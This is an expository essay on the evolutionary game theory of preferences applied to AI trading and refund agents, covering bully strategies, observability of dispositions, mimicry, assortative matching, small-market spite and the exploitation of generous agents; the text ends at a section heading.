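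An agent can gain much more from being tough when the other side's only sensible response is to give way. Suppose two purchasing agents want the last batch of a scarce part, and each can either insist on all of it or offer to share. If both offer to share, each earns 2. If one insists and the other offers to share, the first earns 4 and the second earns 0. If both insist, the seller loses patience and each loses 1. Game theorists call this kind of game Hawk-Dove.

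When two payoff maximisers meet, each insists with probability 2/3 and earns 2/3 on average. Now suppose a few *hawks* enter, agents that always insist and are known to do so. A payoff maximiser that meets a hawk gives way, because it gets 0 by giving way and −1 by insisting. If hawks make up a share *h* of the population, they earn 4(1 − *h*) − *h* on average, while payoff maximisers earn (2/3)(1 − *h*). Hawks therefore earn almost 4 when they are rare. As they spread, they meet each other more often, and the two average payoffs become equal when *h* is 10/13, or about 77 per cent.

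Abhijit Banerjee and Jörgen Weibull showed in 1995 that a mixture of this kind is stable if the only possible types are hawks, payoff maximisers and *doves*, which always share. They called a choice like insisting a *bully* strategy, meaning one that earns more than the opponent whenever the opponent plays a best reply to it. Everyone in the mixed population earns 2/13, or about 0.15, but would earn 2 if all shared. A dove that enters this population earns nothing, because hawks take everything from it, and so do payoff maximisers as soon as they recognise it.

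This result is unfavourable to generous agents, but it depends heavily on the short list of types. An agent that shares with its own kind and behaves like a payoff maximiser towards everyone else can invade, because it earns 2 instead of two thirds when it meets another like itself and does no worse in any other encounter. A population that shares can also be stable if its agents share only with counterparts that are certain to share and otherwise insist. The outcome in a market with visible dispositions may therefore depend on whether any developer has built an agent that can tell which counterparts will share.

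### How general the commitment effect is

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, explain why examples like these are so easy to find. A disposition affects an agent's payoff directly, through its own choices, and indirectly, through its counterpart's choices. A payoff maximiser is at the top of its payoff curve, where the curve is flat, so the direct effect of a slight departure barely lowers its payoff. The indirect effect, through the counterpart's response, need not be negligible.

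In the pricing example, an altruist with a weight of one third loses 0.0037 by charging too much and gains 0.0055 from its rival's response. With a weight of 0.03, it loses 0.00003 and gains 0.00045, about sixteen times as much. In a companion paper, Heifetz and colleagues proved that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of distortion of an agent's preferences, some amount of the distortion benefits the agent.

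They also give a rule for whether a disposition or its opposite survives. The rule multiplies three signs: whether the agent gains or loses when the counterpart does more, whether the counterpart wants to do more or less when the agent does more, and whether the disposition makes the agent do more or less. For altruism between agents that set prices, all three signs are positive, so altruism survives. Between agents that set quantities, all three are negative, so their product is negative and altruism's opposite survives.

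The rule applies whether or not a disposition is admirable or even sensible. An agent that overestimates demand will sell too much, and in the quantity game its rivals will respond by selling less, just as they do with a spiteful agent. The mistake itself is therefore profitable as long as rivals can see it, whereas in the previous section a mistaken agent could benefit from generosity that offset its mistake. Heifetz and his co-authors apply their method to overconfidence as well as to altruism and spite.

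If each pair of types has a single equilibrium and some further conditions hold, the population provably converges on one type from any starting mix that includes all types. Selection need only make types with higher payoffs grow faster. This result does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma. A payoff maximiser there strictly prefers to defect, and raising the value it places on mutual cooperation from 3 to 3.1 or 4 does not change its behaviour. Cooperation becomes possible only when that value reaches 5. Small adjustments to an agent's preferences can therefore benefit it in a market where agents set prices, but make no difference in one where they can only keep or break a promise.

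Selection does not always settle on one type, either. Cheikbossian and Peña modelled agents that contribute effort to a shared project, and varied how easily one agent's effort can replace another's. In pairs with strongly complementary efforts, the stable weight on the other's payoff was about 0.17. It fell to −0.25 when efforts were easier to replace. When they were easier still, simulated populations first moved towards −0.67 and then split into groups with different dispositions that coexisted. They could coexist because efforts were so replaceable that if one agent contributed less, its partner made up the difference. In groups of four, the commitment effect was weaker because one agent's disposition matters less to each of the others. At one intermediate level of replaceability, populations matched in pairs split after reaching about −0.52, while those matched in groups of four did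 not split and stayed at about −0.20.

Counterparts can respond to an agent's disposition without observing it directly. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs of agents that adjusted their strategies while playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A selfish learner adopted any small change in strategy that raised its own payoff. The other kind of learner tried to raise the pair's total payoff when the two were earning similar amounts, and to reduce the difference when they weren't. Neither kind was told anything about the other's aims.

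In a version where cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the other player's by 2, only about 6 per cent of pairs of selfish learners ended up cooperating after starting from random strategies. If just one of the two was the other kind of learner, most pairs cooperated. That learner began by cooperating occasionally, even though this lowered its own payoff, and moved towards strategies that rewarded cooperation and punished defection. Its selfish opponent then learned that it earned more by cooperating. The commitment effect arose here without the opponent inspecting anyone's preferences, because it only had to learn what its own choices led to.

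McAvoy and colleagues then let selection act on the learning rules themselves. Selfish learning became unstable in many classic games when learning rules changed more slowly than strategies, but selection favoured it when the two changed at a similar speed. A deployer that replaced a cooperative agent after a few poor weeks might therefore take the early losses from cooperation without giving any counterpart time to learn to respond.

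## Partial visibility and the imitation of cooperative agents

Two purchasing agents from different firms will usually know something about each other, but not everything. One firm might publish its agent's instructions while the other keeps them private, or the two agents might have dealt with each other before. In their 2007 model, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya described such cases with a single number, the *observability* *p*, which ranges from 0 (dispositions are hidden) to 1 (dispositions are visible). Before choosing, each agent sees its counterpart's exact preferences with probability *p*. Otherwise it knows only how common each type is in the population. Whether one agent sees the other's preferences is independent of whether the other sees its own, and neither finds out whether it has been seen.

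When *p* = 0, stable behaviour has to be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, and when *p* = 1, it has to be efficient. It is only partly right to assume that stable behaviour is still a Nash equilibrium when *p* is low and that efficiency is enough for stability when *p* is high, as two games show.

### How a little visibility can undo a bad outcome

Dekel and his co-authors use a coordination game as their example. Suppose two purchasing agents can each commit to a joint bulk order or buy alone. Each earns 6 if both commit and 2 if both buy alone. If only one commits, it earns 0 and the other earns 5. Buying alone is a strict equilibrium, so when dispositions are hidden, a population that always buys alone can be stable, even though everyone could earn 6.

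Now a few entrants arrive that commit only when they recognise each other. They earn 2 from residents, just as residents do. When two entrants meet and *p* is 0.1, there are three possibilities:

| Who recognises whom | Probability | Average payoff of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Both recognise each other | 0.01 | 6 |
| Only one recognises the other | 0.18 | 2.5 |
| Neither does | 0.81 | 2 |

On average, entrants earn 6*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(1 − *p*)² from each other, which is 2.13 here. The formula simplifies to 2 + *p* + 3*p*², so whenever *p* is above zero, entrants earn more than 2 and buying alone is no longer stable.

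Most of this gain comes from meetings in which only one entrant recognises the other. The one that commits earns nothing, but together they earn 5, compared with 4 if both had bought alone. If the agent that held back earned 3 instead of 5, the entrants would do better than residents only when *p* was above 0.2.

The entrants also need an unusually strong preference for joint orders. When one entrant recognises another, there is only a one in ten chance that the other has recognised it too. A payoff maximiser would value committing at 0.6 and buying alone at 2.3, so it would buy alone. An agent that valued a joint order at 24 instead of 6 would value committing at 2.4, so it would commit. Committing costs the agent's deployer money on average but benefits the counterpart by more, and over many meetings each entrant receives this benefit as often as it provides it.

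The example depends on recognition never being mistaken. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) showed that if the signal about a counterpart's preferences is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium is stable, however often agents receive the signal. Suppose that 60 per cent of entrants and 40 per cent of residents show some sign, and that entrants commit whenever they see it. Entrants then average 1.2 from residents and 3.68 from each other. Residents average 2 from each other and 3.2 from entrants, which sometimes commit to them by mistake. Entrants earn less than residents until they make up more than 62 per cent of the population. A few cooperative entrants can therefore gain more from a sign that is seldom available but never wrong than from one that is always available but often wrong.

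### Why cooperation needs full visibility in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the running game, a little visibility also makes mutual defection unstable. Entrants that cooperate only when they recognise another entrant earn 3*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² against each other, which simplifies to 1 + 3*p* − *p*², while residents earn 1. Conditional cooperators that value mutual cooperation at 6 will cooperate on recognition if *p* is above one half. At *p* = 0.1, they would have to value it above 14.

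But Dekel and his co-authors found that cooperation is stable only when *p* is exactly 1, and that just below 1 there may be no stable outcome. This is surprising because an agent that always defects does badly at high visibility. The last column below assumes that conditional cooperators cooperate with counterparts they can't identify and defect against known defectors.

| *p* | Cooperative entrants, from each other (defectors earn 1) | A lone defector among conditional cooperators (who earn 3) |
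|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.29 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.89 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.0 |

At *p* = 0.9, subtler entrants cause the trouble. With full visibility, conditional cooperators that valued mutual cooperation at exactly 5 kept out every exploiter because they cooperated only with agents certain to cooperate. With less than full visibility, they must sometimes deal with a stranger. Suppose one agent in ten thousand always defects. An agent with a value of 5 then expects a value of 4.9995 from cooperating with a stranger and 4.9996 from defecting, so it defects. Other agents can no longer be certain that it will cooperate, so they defect even when they recognise it, and cooperation collapses everywhere.

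Agents with a value slightly above 5 would keep cooperating with strangers. But an entrant they recognised could exploit their tolerance of occasional defection, as it could under full visibility, so no value avoids both problems.

Such exploitation may do little harm in practice. The exploiter earns barely more than residents whose value is just above 5, and under replicator dynamics a type with such a small advantage spreads slowly. A market could therefore stay close to full cooperation for a long time without being stable in the theory's sense.

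In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2019), Heller and Mohlin used a similar definition of stability and found that games like the Prisoner's Dilemma have no stable state at any *p* strictly between 0 and 1. Such a population may cycle, though their result does not show that it will. Conditional cooperators that recognise each other spread among defectors. Once they are common, they cooperate with strangers too, and agents that cooperate only six times in ten can exploit them. Those agents punish nobody, so when they become common, agents that always defect earn 3.4 to their 2.44 and take over. The cycle can then start again. Thomas Wiseman and Okan Yilankaya (2001) analysed similar cycles in a Prisoner's Dilemma where players could exchange costless messages before choosing. In a market that cycled like this, the share of generous agents in any one year would be a poor guide to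 their long-run prospects.

### Agents that imitate cooperators

In these models, an agent that sees its counterpart's preferences always sees the true ones. A *mimic* shows the signs of a cooperative disposition and then defects. For example, a deployer could publish cooperative instructions for its purchasing agent but run it on different ones.

Suppose a share *m* of the population are perfect mimics, and everyone else cooperates with any agent that looks cooperative. Mimics earn 5(1 − *m*) + *m*, or 5 − 4*m*, while genuine cooperators earn 3(1 − *m*). The difference is 2 − *m*, the same advantage that defectors had when dispositions were hidden. Perfect mimicry therefore removes the whole benefit of visibility for cooperators, even if every agent can inspect every other.

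The lecture slides *Recent Developments in Evolution* state the objection in general terms. Whenever the preferences in a population differ from material payoffs, an agent would do better by imitating those preferences while caring only about its material payoff. Selection therefore favours such imitators as soon as they can arise, even if no one plans the deception.

Larry Samuelson raised the problem in *Introduction to the Evolution of Preferences* (2001), which introduced the journal issue containing the early results on hidden preferences. He argued that the theory depended on observable preferences, and could meet the challenge only if observability were itself "endogenously determined within the model". In other words, a model should explain why agents can see each other's preferences rather than assume a value of *p*.

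The usual defence of assuming that preferences are visible is that people reveal their feelings involuntarily, through a tightening of the lips or a flash of the eyes. Robson and Samuelson (2011) replied in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* that these signals, and their connection to the feelings behind them, are also products of evolution. "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible", they wrote, since there are plenty of examples among both animals and people. They considered the indirect evolutionary approach incomplete until a single model covers how preferences, signals about them, and reactions to those signals evolve.

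### Imperfect signals, costly signals and wrong beliefs

One reply starts from Frank's example of the blusher: a blush is hard to fake, and it can be useful without identifying every liar. Suppose 90 per cent of conditional cooperators show a sign of honesty, 20 per cent of mimics fake it, and no agent knows whether its own sign was visible. If cooperators make up between about 22 and 90 per cent of the population, they can cooperate with counterparts that show the sign and defect against the rest. When cooperators make up half the population, they earn 1.85 on average and mimics earn 1.40, so cooperators spread.

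Conditional cooperators do not take over completely. When mimics fall below about a tenth of the population, an agent without the sign is more likely to be an honest agent whose sign failed than a mimic. Conditional cooperators then cooperate with everyone, mimics earn almost 5, and their share rises again. Imperfect signals can therefore sustain a mostly cooperative population with a minority of mimics.

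This answers the objection only if faking stays difficult. Selection among mimics favours those that fake the sign best, and if mimics succeeded 60 per cent of the time, they would earn more than cooperators whatever each type's share of the population.

To deter mimics but not honest agents, a sign of good intentions must either cost mimics more or keep its value longer for honest agents. In the running game, convincing a conditional cooperator of one's good intentions is worth 2 to an honest agent, which then earns 3 instead of 1, and 4 to a mimic, which earns 5 instead of 1. If the sign costs both the same and lasts for only one dealing, any cost high enough to deter mimics also deters honest agents. Suppose instead that the sign costs 6 and lasts for four dealings, but a mimic loses it after its first defection. The sign is then worth 8 to an honest agent and 4 to a mimic, so only the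 honest agent profits from buying it.

Ed Hopkins's *Competitive Altruism, Mentalizing and Signalling* (2014) explains why costly signals of altruism may be especially valuable for agents with a *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute stable preferences to others. Such an agent can use what it learns about a counterpart in one game to predict how the counterpart will behave in another.

Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, gave Samuelson a different answer, showing that altruism can spread even if nobody can see it. She dropped the assumption that agents have correct expectations. In her model, an agent's beliefs only have to fit what it has observed itself, and an agent that never trusts anyone doesn't observe what would happen if it did.

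Her example is a short version of the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue:

1. If the first player stops at once, it earns 1 and the second earns 0.
2. If the second player stops next, it earns 2 and the first earns 0.
3. If the first player then stops, it earns 3 and the second earns 1. If it continues, the first earns 2 and the second earns 4.

Altruists here maximise the pair's total payoff, so they always continue. Selfish players expect others to stop early, so they stop at the first opportunity. If altruists make up a share *q* of the population and each player is equally likely to move first or second, altruists earn 3*q* on average and selfish players earn 0.5 + *q*. Altruists therefore spread once they make up more than a quarter of the population.

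When altruists exceed a third, a selfish first player would do better to continue once and stop at its next turn, but it never learns this because it always stops immediately. The result is therefore fragile, since a deployer could discover the opportunity by trying a different agent for a few weeks or buying data on how other agents behave.

### When deception evolves too

Heller and Mohlin's model comes closer to what Samuelson asked for, because preferences and the ability to deceive evolve together. Each agent has a preference and a level of sophistication. The lowest level carries no fitness penalty, and the penalty rises with each higher level. Agents meet at random in a large population, and when their levels differ, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other.

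Heller and Mohlin assume that successful deception is extremely powerful. The deceiver sees its victim's preferences, knows that the deception has worked, and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then chooses its best reply to that false belief. Without deception, the agents see each other's true preferences and play an equilibrium.

They found that in almost all games, every agent in a stable population must play the efficient outcome in every match. They reuse the secret handshake argument, with entrants as sophisticated as the type they imitate. When deception is easy and takes few resources, this requirement still holds, but a stable population may not exist.

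In games where an agent can punish its counterpart by holding it below the efficient payoff, the efficient outcome can be stable if and only if the *deviation gain* is no greater than the *effective cost of deception*. The deviation gain is what an agent can gain by departing from the efficient outcome while its counterpart sticks to it. The effective cost of deception is the smallest ratio, across the higher levels, of a level's cost to its chance of deceiving an agent at the lowest level.

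In the running game, the deviation gain is 5 − 3 = 2. Suppose there is one useful higher level, which deceives a basic agent half the time. A mimic at this level defects when its deception works and cooperates otherwise, so it earns 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 before costs. If the level costs 1.2, the effective cost of deception is 2.4, the mimic ends up with 2.8, and cooperation can be stable. If the level costs 0.8, the effective cost is 1.6, the mimic ends up with 3.2, and no stable state exists. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such a population would cycle endlessly between periods of naive cooperation and periods when agents of different sophistication coexist and play inefficiently.

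When cooperation is stable in this model, every agent is at the lowest level of sophistication, because sophistication reduces an agent's payoff, and a less sophisticated cooperator would do better. Heller and Mohlin also analysed preferences that depend on the counterpart's type, so that agents can refuse to cooperate with anyone less sophisticated than themselves. A whole population can then stay at a higher level that protects it from deception. If a level that reduces payoffs by 0.5 makes agents hard enough to deceive, everyone in the running game can cooperate and receive a net payoff of 2.5.

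Sophistication can also make everyone worse off. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, Heller and Mohlin describe a stable population in which almost everyone gives up 1 unit of payoff to be able to deceive the few remaining basic agents. Everyone gets a payoff close to −1, though they would all average 0 if nobody had done so.

Their answer to the mimicry objection depends heavily on what agents see when deception fails. If an agent sees its counterpart's preferences in those cases with any probability below 1, cooperation in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma is unstable, however much deception lowers the deceiver's payoff. The conflict between trusting strangers and tolerating unreliable counterparts then returns even without mimics. An outcome that is both efficient and a Nash equilibrium avoids this problem and can be stable at every level of visibility. The trading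 platform that fined agents 3 for lying to an honest counterpart created such an outcome, since a mimic that fooled a cooperator there would earn 2 instead of the 3 it could have earned by cooperating.

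## Who meets whom, and how many competitors there are

Purchasing agents on the same trading platform may deal with each other every week and with outsiders only occasionally. If firms on that platform also copy each other's agents, a cooperative agent will meet other cooperative agents more often than it would by chance. Economists call this *assortative matching*. The results so far assumed random matching and a market with too many competitors for any one of them to affect it. Assortative matching helps generous agents, but having only a few competitors usually hurts them.

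### Cooperators that meet their own kind

Let *s* be the probability that a rare entrant meets another entrant. In their survey, Alger and Weibull follow the economist Theodore Bergstrom and define *s* as a resident's chance of meeting a resident minus an entrant's chance of meeting a resident. The two definitions agree when entrants are rare, because residents then almost always meet residents. Under random matching, *s* is 0. Between siblings it can be one half, because a child who inherits a new trait from one parent has an even chance of sharing it with a sibling.

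Suppose agents in the running game have fixed strategies. A rare cooperator among defectors earns 3 when it meets another cooperator and 0 otherwise, which averages 3*s*. Defectors earn 1, so cooperators can enter once *s* exceeds one third. A rare defector among cooperators earns 5(1 − *s*) + *s* on average, or 5 − 4*s*. Cooperators earn 3, so they keep defectors out once *s* exceeds one half.

| *s* | Rare cooperator (defectors earn 1) | Rare defector (cooperators earn 3) | Result |
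|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | All defect |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.4 | The two types coexist |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 | All cooperate |

In the middle row, each type can enter a population of the other. If the strength of sorting doesn't depend on each type's share of the population, the population settles where a third of agents cooperate and both types earn 1.8.

Agents do not need to recognise each other for this to work. The cooperators here cooperate with everyone they meet, including defectors, and they do well only because they meet defectors less often than defectors do.

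### A preference suited to sorting

Which preference does selection favour if agents choose for themselves and cannot see each other's dispositions? Alger and Weibull answered this in *Homo Moralis*, the 2013 article whose results for random matching appeared earlier. Write π(*x*, *y*) for the material payoff from choosing *x* when the counterpart chooses *y*. A *Homo moralis* agent with degree of morality *k* maximises

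(1 − *k*)π(*x*, *y*) + *k*π(*x*, *x*).

The first term is the agent's own payoff, and the second is what it would earn if its counterpart made the same choice. Alger and Weibull compare the second term to Kant's rule of acting only on principles one could want everyone to follow. The formula doesn't include the counterpart's payoff, and the agent doesn't have to believe that its counterpart will copy it.

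Their main result is that *Homo moralis* with *k* = *s* is stable against every type that behaves differently, and that those other types are unstable. A rare entrant that chooses *x* among residents that choose *y* meets residents with probability 1 − *s* and its own kind with probability *s*, so it earns (1 − *s*)π(*x*, *y*) + *s*π(*x*, *x*). Residents with *k* = *s* maximise this expression, so they already make the choice that would earn an entrant the most. An entrant that chooses differently therefore earns less.

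Suppose agents in the running game can only cooperate or defect outright. Against a cooperator, *Homo moralis* values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 5(1 − *k*) + *k*, so it cooperates if *k* is at least one half. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 3*k* and defecting at 1, so it cooperates if *k* is at least one third. Unlike the conditional cooperator, an agent with *k* above one half therefore cooperates even with a counterpart it knows will defect. Without sorting, it would quickly disappear.

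If agents can also defect occasionally, full cooperation needs stronger sorting. At *s* = 0.6, an entrant that always defects earns only 2.6 among cooperators, but one that cooperates five times in six earns about 3.02. Cooperators are safe from occasional defectors only when *s* is at least two thirds.

Weak sorting has no effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it matters when agents can choose how much to contribute. In the shared catalogue example, an agent that contributes *y* while its counterpart contributes *x* earns *x* + *y* − *y*²/2. A payoff maximiser contributes 1, and *Homo moralis* contributes 1 + *k*. With *s* and *k* at one half, a population of *Homo moralis* contributes 1.5 each and earns 1.875 each. An agent that contributes 2 would earn the most if everyone did the same, but when it is rare in this population it earns 1.75. A rare payoff maximiser also earns 1.75, so selection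 works against agents that give too much or too little.

*Homo moralis* also behaves differently from an altruist in the earlier coordination game, where two agents earn 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. In a population that always chooses *b*, an altruist has no reason to switch to *a*, since switching alone leaves both agents with nothing. *Homo moralis* values switching at 2*k* and staying at 1, so it switches when *k* is above one half. Alger uses a similar game to argue that *Homo moralis* is more robust than altruism, because altruists can stay in a poor equilibrium that better coordinated entrants exploit.

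Sorting has limits. When two agents divide a fixed sum, any gain for one is a loss for the other, and *Homo moralis* with *k* below 1 behaves exactly like a payoff maximiser. Two agents haggling only over price would therefore haggle as hard in a strongly sorted market as in an unsorted one. The theory also requires each agent to be equally likely to take either role. This fits purchasing agents that both buy and sell, but not a support agent, which always represents the shop in refund claims.

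If dispositions are visible, sorting combines with the commitment effect. The survey reports that the stable weight on a counterpart's payoff equals *s* when one agent's choice does not change the other's incentives. The weight is higher when choices are complements and lower when they are substitutes. In the headphone example where agents set quantities, the stable weight was −0.2 under random matching. It rises to 0 when *s* is one quarter, and stronger sorting makes altruism stable. Because the counterparts are rival sellers, altruism between them would make their customers pay more.

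### Partners that agents choose

In all these models, agents do not choose whom they meet. *Homo Moralis* states that when matching is imposed and preferences are hidden, agents can neither choose partners nor mimic other types. A real purchasing agent can often choose its supplier, and how much sorting occurs then depends on what it can find out about suppliers.

Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, let preferences determine both whom agents pair with and how they play. In their model, a matching is stable if no agent wants to break its agreement with its partner about what to do, and no two agents could both get an outcome they prefer by leaving to form a new pair. Partners may agree to use a shared coin toss to assign roles.

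When types are visible, payoff maximisers and agents that maximise the pair's total payoff can both fail. Payoff maximisers may have no way to keep an agreement that would benefit both, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that maximise the total can keep it, but they don't mind how the total is divided. Suppose two agents produce 8 together if one prepares the data and the other signs the contract, with 1 going to the first and 7 to the second, while any other arrangement gives each of them 2. An agent that cares only about the total will always prepare the data for a partner that always signs.

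Wang and Wu identify two classes of preference that avoid both problems:

- *Morally constrained selfish* agents put efficient play first and their own payoff second. One that is always left with the 1 can find another of its kind and toss a coin for the roles, so that each averages 4.
- *Parochial efficient* agents get value only from dealing with their own type, and with their own type they maximise the total.

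If types are hidden, agents must rely on public *labels*. They know the mix of types behind each label, but not any individual agent's type. A morally constrained selfish agent may now stay in a bad partnership, because a stranger that accepts its offer of a coin toss might be another type and behave differently. Parochial efficient agents still leave, because they get nothing they value from other types and so lose nothing they value if a new partner is unsuitable. Wang and Wu show that these agents earn at least as much as any competing type, whatever their share of the population.

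This is an exception to the rule that payoff maximisers win when dispositions are hidden, but it depends on more than preferences. Agents need labels they can act on, and must be able to find and switch partners without friction. The labels must also be consistent with a stable matching, so a label that covered both cooperators and defectors could not last if the cooperators could profitably regroup. Wang and Wu analyse the stable outcomes, not how agents reach them, though they suggest informally that labels could become more precise if everyone can see who switches partners and how they behave afterwards. For that to happen in a market, there would need to be reliable records of conduct, attached to identities that a defector cannot easily replace.

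Partner choice helps cooperators less when it relies on a fixed, imperfect label. Suppose 90 per cent of cooperators and 20 per cent of defectors carry a mark of good conduct. Marked agents deal only with each other, as do unmarked agents, and every agent plays a fixed strategy in the running game.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator | Defector's chance of meeting a cooperator | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn |
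|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 8% | 0.90 | 1.31 |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 2.24 | 2.01 |
| 90% | 93% | 62% | 2.79 | 3.47 |

Cooperators' share grows only while they make up between about 24 and 74 per cent of agents. When cooperators are very rare, almost every agent with the mark is a defector, so *s* is practically zero and cooperators can't spread. Imposed sorting avoids this problem, because when a new type spreads within one platform or group of firms, its members meet each other from the beginning.

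Exploiters can choose partners too. Suppose a lenient shop gains 10 in later sales from each honest refund claim it grants, because the customer stays, and loses 30 on each false one. Leniency then pays if fewer than a quarter of claims are false. When 20 per cent are false, the shop gains 2 per claim on average. If dishonest customers learn which shop is lenient and push the false share to 40 per cent, it loses 6 per claim. Partner choice therefore helps a generous agent only if the agent can turn some counterparts away, or if honest customers seek it out at least as eagerly as dishonest ones.

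### When competitors are few

In a small market, an agent faces a different mix of counterparts than its rivals do, even if matching is random, because it never meets itself. Suppose that five firms' agents share the catalogue work in random pairs, and all of them contribute 1 and earn 1.5. If one firm switches to an agent that contributes 0.75, that agent's earnings fall to 1.469. But each of the other four meets it a quarter of the time and earns only 1.25 when it does, so their average falls further, to 1.438, which leaves the firm that switched ahead of its rivals.

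Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the standard definition of evolutionary stability to finite populations and contests of different sizes. He found that in a finite population, a player with a stable strategy acts to lower its competitors' payoffs as well as to raise its own. He called this behaviour "spiteful" and found that it is stronger in smaller populations.

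With *N* agents, each resident meets a lone entrant with probability 1/(*N* − 1), so the entrant gains its largest lead over the residents by maximising its own payoff minus 1/(*N* − 1) times its counterpart's. The weight on the counterpart's payoff is −1 with two agents, −0.25 with five and about −0.01 with a hundred. In the catalogue example, the stable contribution is 1 − 1/(*N* − 1), or 0.75 with five agents. When all five contribute 0.75, each earns 1.219 instead of 1.5. Unlike the spite in the quantity-setting example, this spite doesn't have to be visible to the counterpart, because the agent gains nothing from the counterpart's reaction.

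Rules that protect cooperation can also fail when there are few agents. When the trading platform fined agents 3 for lying to an honest counterpart, a lone defector among cooperators earned 2, less than the 3 it would have earned by cooperating. In a market with three agents, however, each cooperator meets that defector half the time and gets nothing from it, so cooperators average 1.5 and the defector earns more than they do. The fine works as intended with more than four agents, but with three it would have to exceed 3.5.

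An agent can harm its rivals by refusing bad deals. In a model by Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler, which Alger and Weibull describe, players take turns proposing how to split 2, and a rejected offer leaves both with nothing. Suppose the only choices are an even split and one that gives the responder 0.2. Payoff maximisers accept either. Now put one agent that rejects unfair offers among seven payoff maximisers, and suppose everyone makes the unfair offer. The refuser earns 1.8 as proposer and 0 as responder. The others earn 0.2 as responders but lose their 1.8 as proposers whenever they meet the refuser, so they average 1.74 in total. The refuser is ahead even though it gives up 0.2 each time it rejects an offer. With ten players it only ties with the others, and with more than ten it falls behind. If refusers became common enough, proposers would do better to offer an even split, and a disposition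 that began as spite would enforce fairness.

Other models give less encouraging results. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, studied small groups of players, such as neighbouring countries, that can accept a peaceful division of resources or fight. Players with stable preferences rejected divisions that players maximising their own payoff would have accepted. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* finds that when contests are costly to enter, selection in a finite population makes players enter more often and put in more effort than in a Nash equilibrium.

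All of this assumes that success depends on doing better than competitors. That assumption fits a market in which firms copy whichever competitor earned the most. It fits badly if each deployer keeps its agent as long as the agent covers its costs, because the firm that switched in the catalogue example would notice only that its profit had fallen. Population size also matters. Ok and Vega-Redondo found that when preferences are hidden, payoff maximisers may be unstable in small populations but are stable above some population size.

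### Few developers, many copies

A market for AI agents could have thousands of deployers and only a handful of developers. Because the pressure towards spite depends on the number of competitors, it would depend on whether selection acts mainly on deployers' choices or on developers' models.

Agents built on a widely used model will often meet each other, but a large market share is different from assortative matching and does not make cooperation safe. Suppose a developer supplies 40 per cent of the agents in the running game, all agents defect, and matching is random. The developer then releases an update that makes its agents always cooperate. They meet copies of themselves 40 per cent of the time and earn 1.2 on average, up from 1. Everyone else's agents meet them equally often and earn 2.6. The update makes the developer's customers better off, but they could do better still by switching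 to a rival's model.

The two results differ because one compares the developer with its own past and the other compares it with its rivals. A developer that considered only its own customers' earnings would want to make this change whenever its share was above one third. Selection among deployers would work against the change at any share, unless firms using the developer's model dealt mainly with each other or its agents could recognise their copies and defect against the rest.

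Copies weaken the small-market effect. Among the five firms, spite gave a firm an advantage because it never had to deal with its own meaner agent. Suppose instead that three developers each supply a third of the agents and matching is random. If one developer makes its agents contribute less to the catalogue, its own customers meet those agents in a third of their dealings, exactly as often as its rivals' customers do. The developer gets no further ahead by making its agents contribute less than 1.

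Platforms that route business have more direct control over sorting. A platform that sees how every deal ends could pair an agent with another that has the same record six times out of ten, and at random otherwise. An outright defector among cooperators would then earn 2.6 to their 3. In the refund case, a platform could send customers with clean records to the lenient shop. If that reduced the shop's share of false claims to 10 per cent, the shop would gain 6 per claim instead of 2. The platform can do this even if neither side can judge the other in advance, but its own revenue may depend on something other than good sorting, such as the number of sales. A platform that routed customers purely by price would send them to whichever shop had the lowest costs, which would favour shops that refuse doubtful refunds because they have one cost fewer to cover.

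## Generosity that can be exploited and generosity that cannot

A counterpart *exploits* a generous agent when it takes more because of the generosity and gives nothing back. A customer exploits a shop if he invents a fault because he knows the shop won't check, or if he talks its agent into a discount on something he would have bought at full price. Someone with broken headphones and no proof also does better with a lenient agent than with a strict one, but she isn't necessarily exploiting the shop, because she may well buy there again.

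The damage an exploiter can do depends on what makes the agent stop giving. The table reuses the refund numbers from the previous section, where the shop gains 10 in later sales from granting an honest claim and loses 30 on a false one. The honest customer makes one claim in a year and the exploiter makes five, all without proof.

| Agent | What it does with claims that lack proof | Shop's result, honest customer | Shop's result, exploiter |
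|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditionally generous | Grants them all | 10 | −150 |
| Conditionally generous | Grants them until it catches the customer lying | 10 | −30 |
| Capped | Grants at most two per customer | 10 | −60 |
| Self-protective | Refuses them | 0 | 0 |
| Spiteful | Refuses them and spends 5 each time on making trouble for the customer | −5 | −25 |

The conditionally generous agent loses 30 because it discovers the first lie only after paying, for example when the headphones come back in working order. It needs some way to detect false claims. The capped agent only has to count refunds, but it will refund an honest customer with three faulty pairs only twice. Both agents must also recognise a returning customer, since anyone who can open a new account for each claim gets a clean record and a fresh budget.

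If a fixed share *q* of customers are exploiters, the unconditionally generous agent earns 10(1 − *q*) − 150*q* on average. This is more than the self-protective agent's 0 when *q* is below about 6 per cent. The limit is 14 per cent for the capped agent and 25 per cent for the conditionally generous one. If each exploiter made twenty claims instead of five, the limit for unconditional generosity would fall below 2 per cent and the other two limits would not change. The spiteful agent earns less than the self-protective agent with both types of customer, so spite could spread only through effects not included in the table, such as harm to a rival in a small market.

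### How people treat cooperative machines

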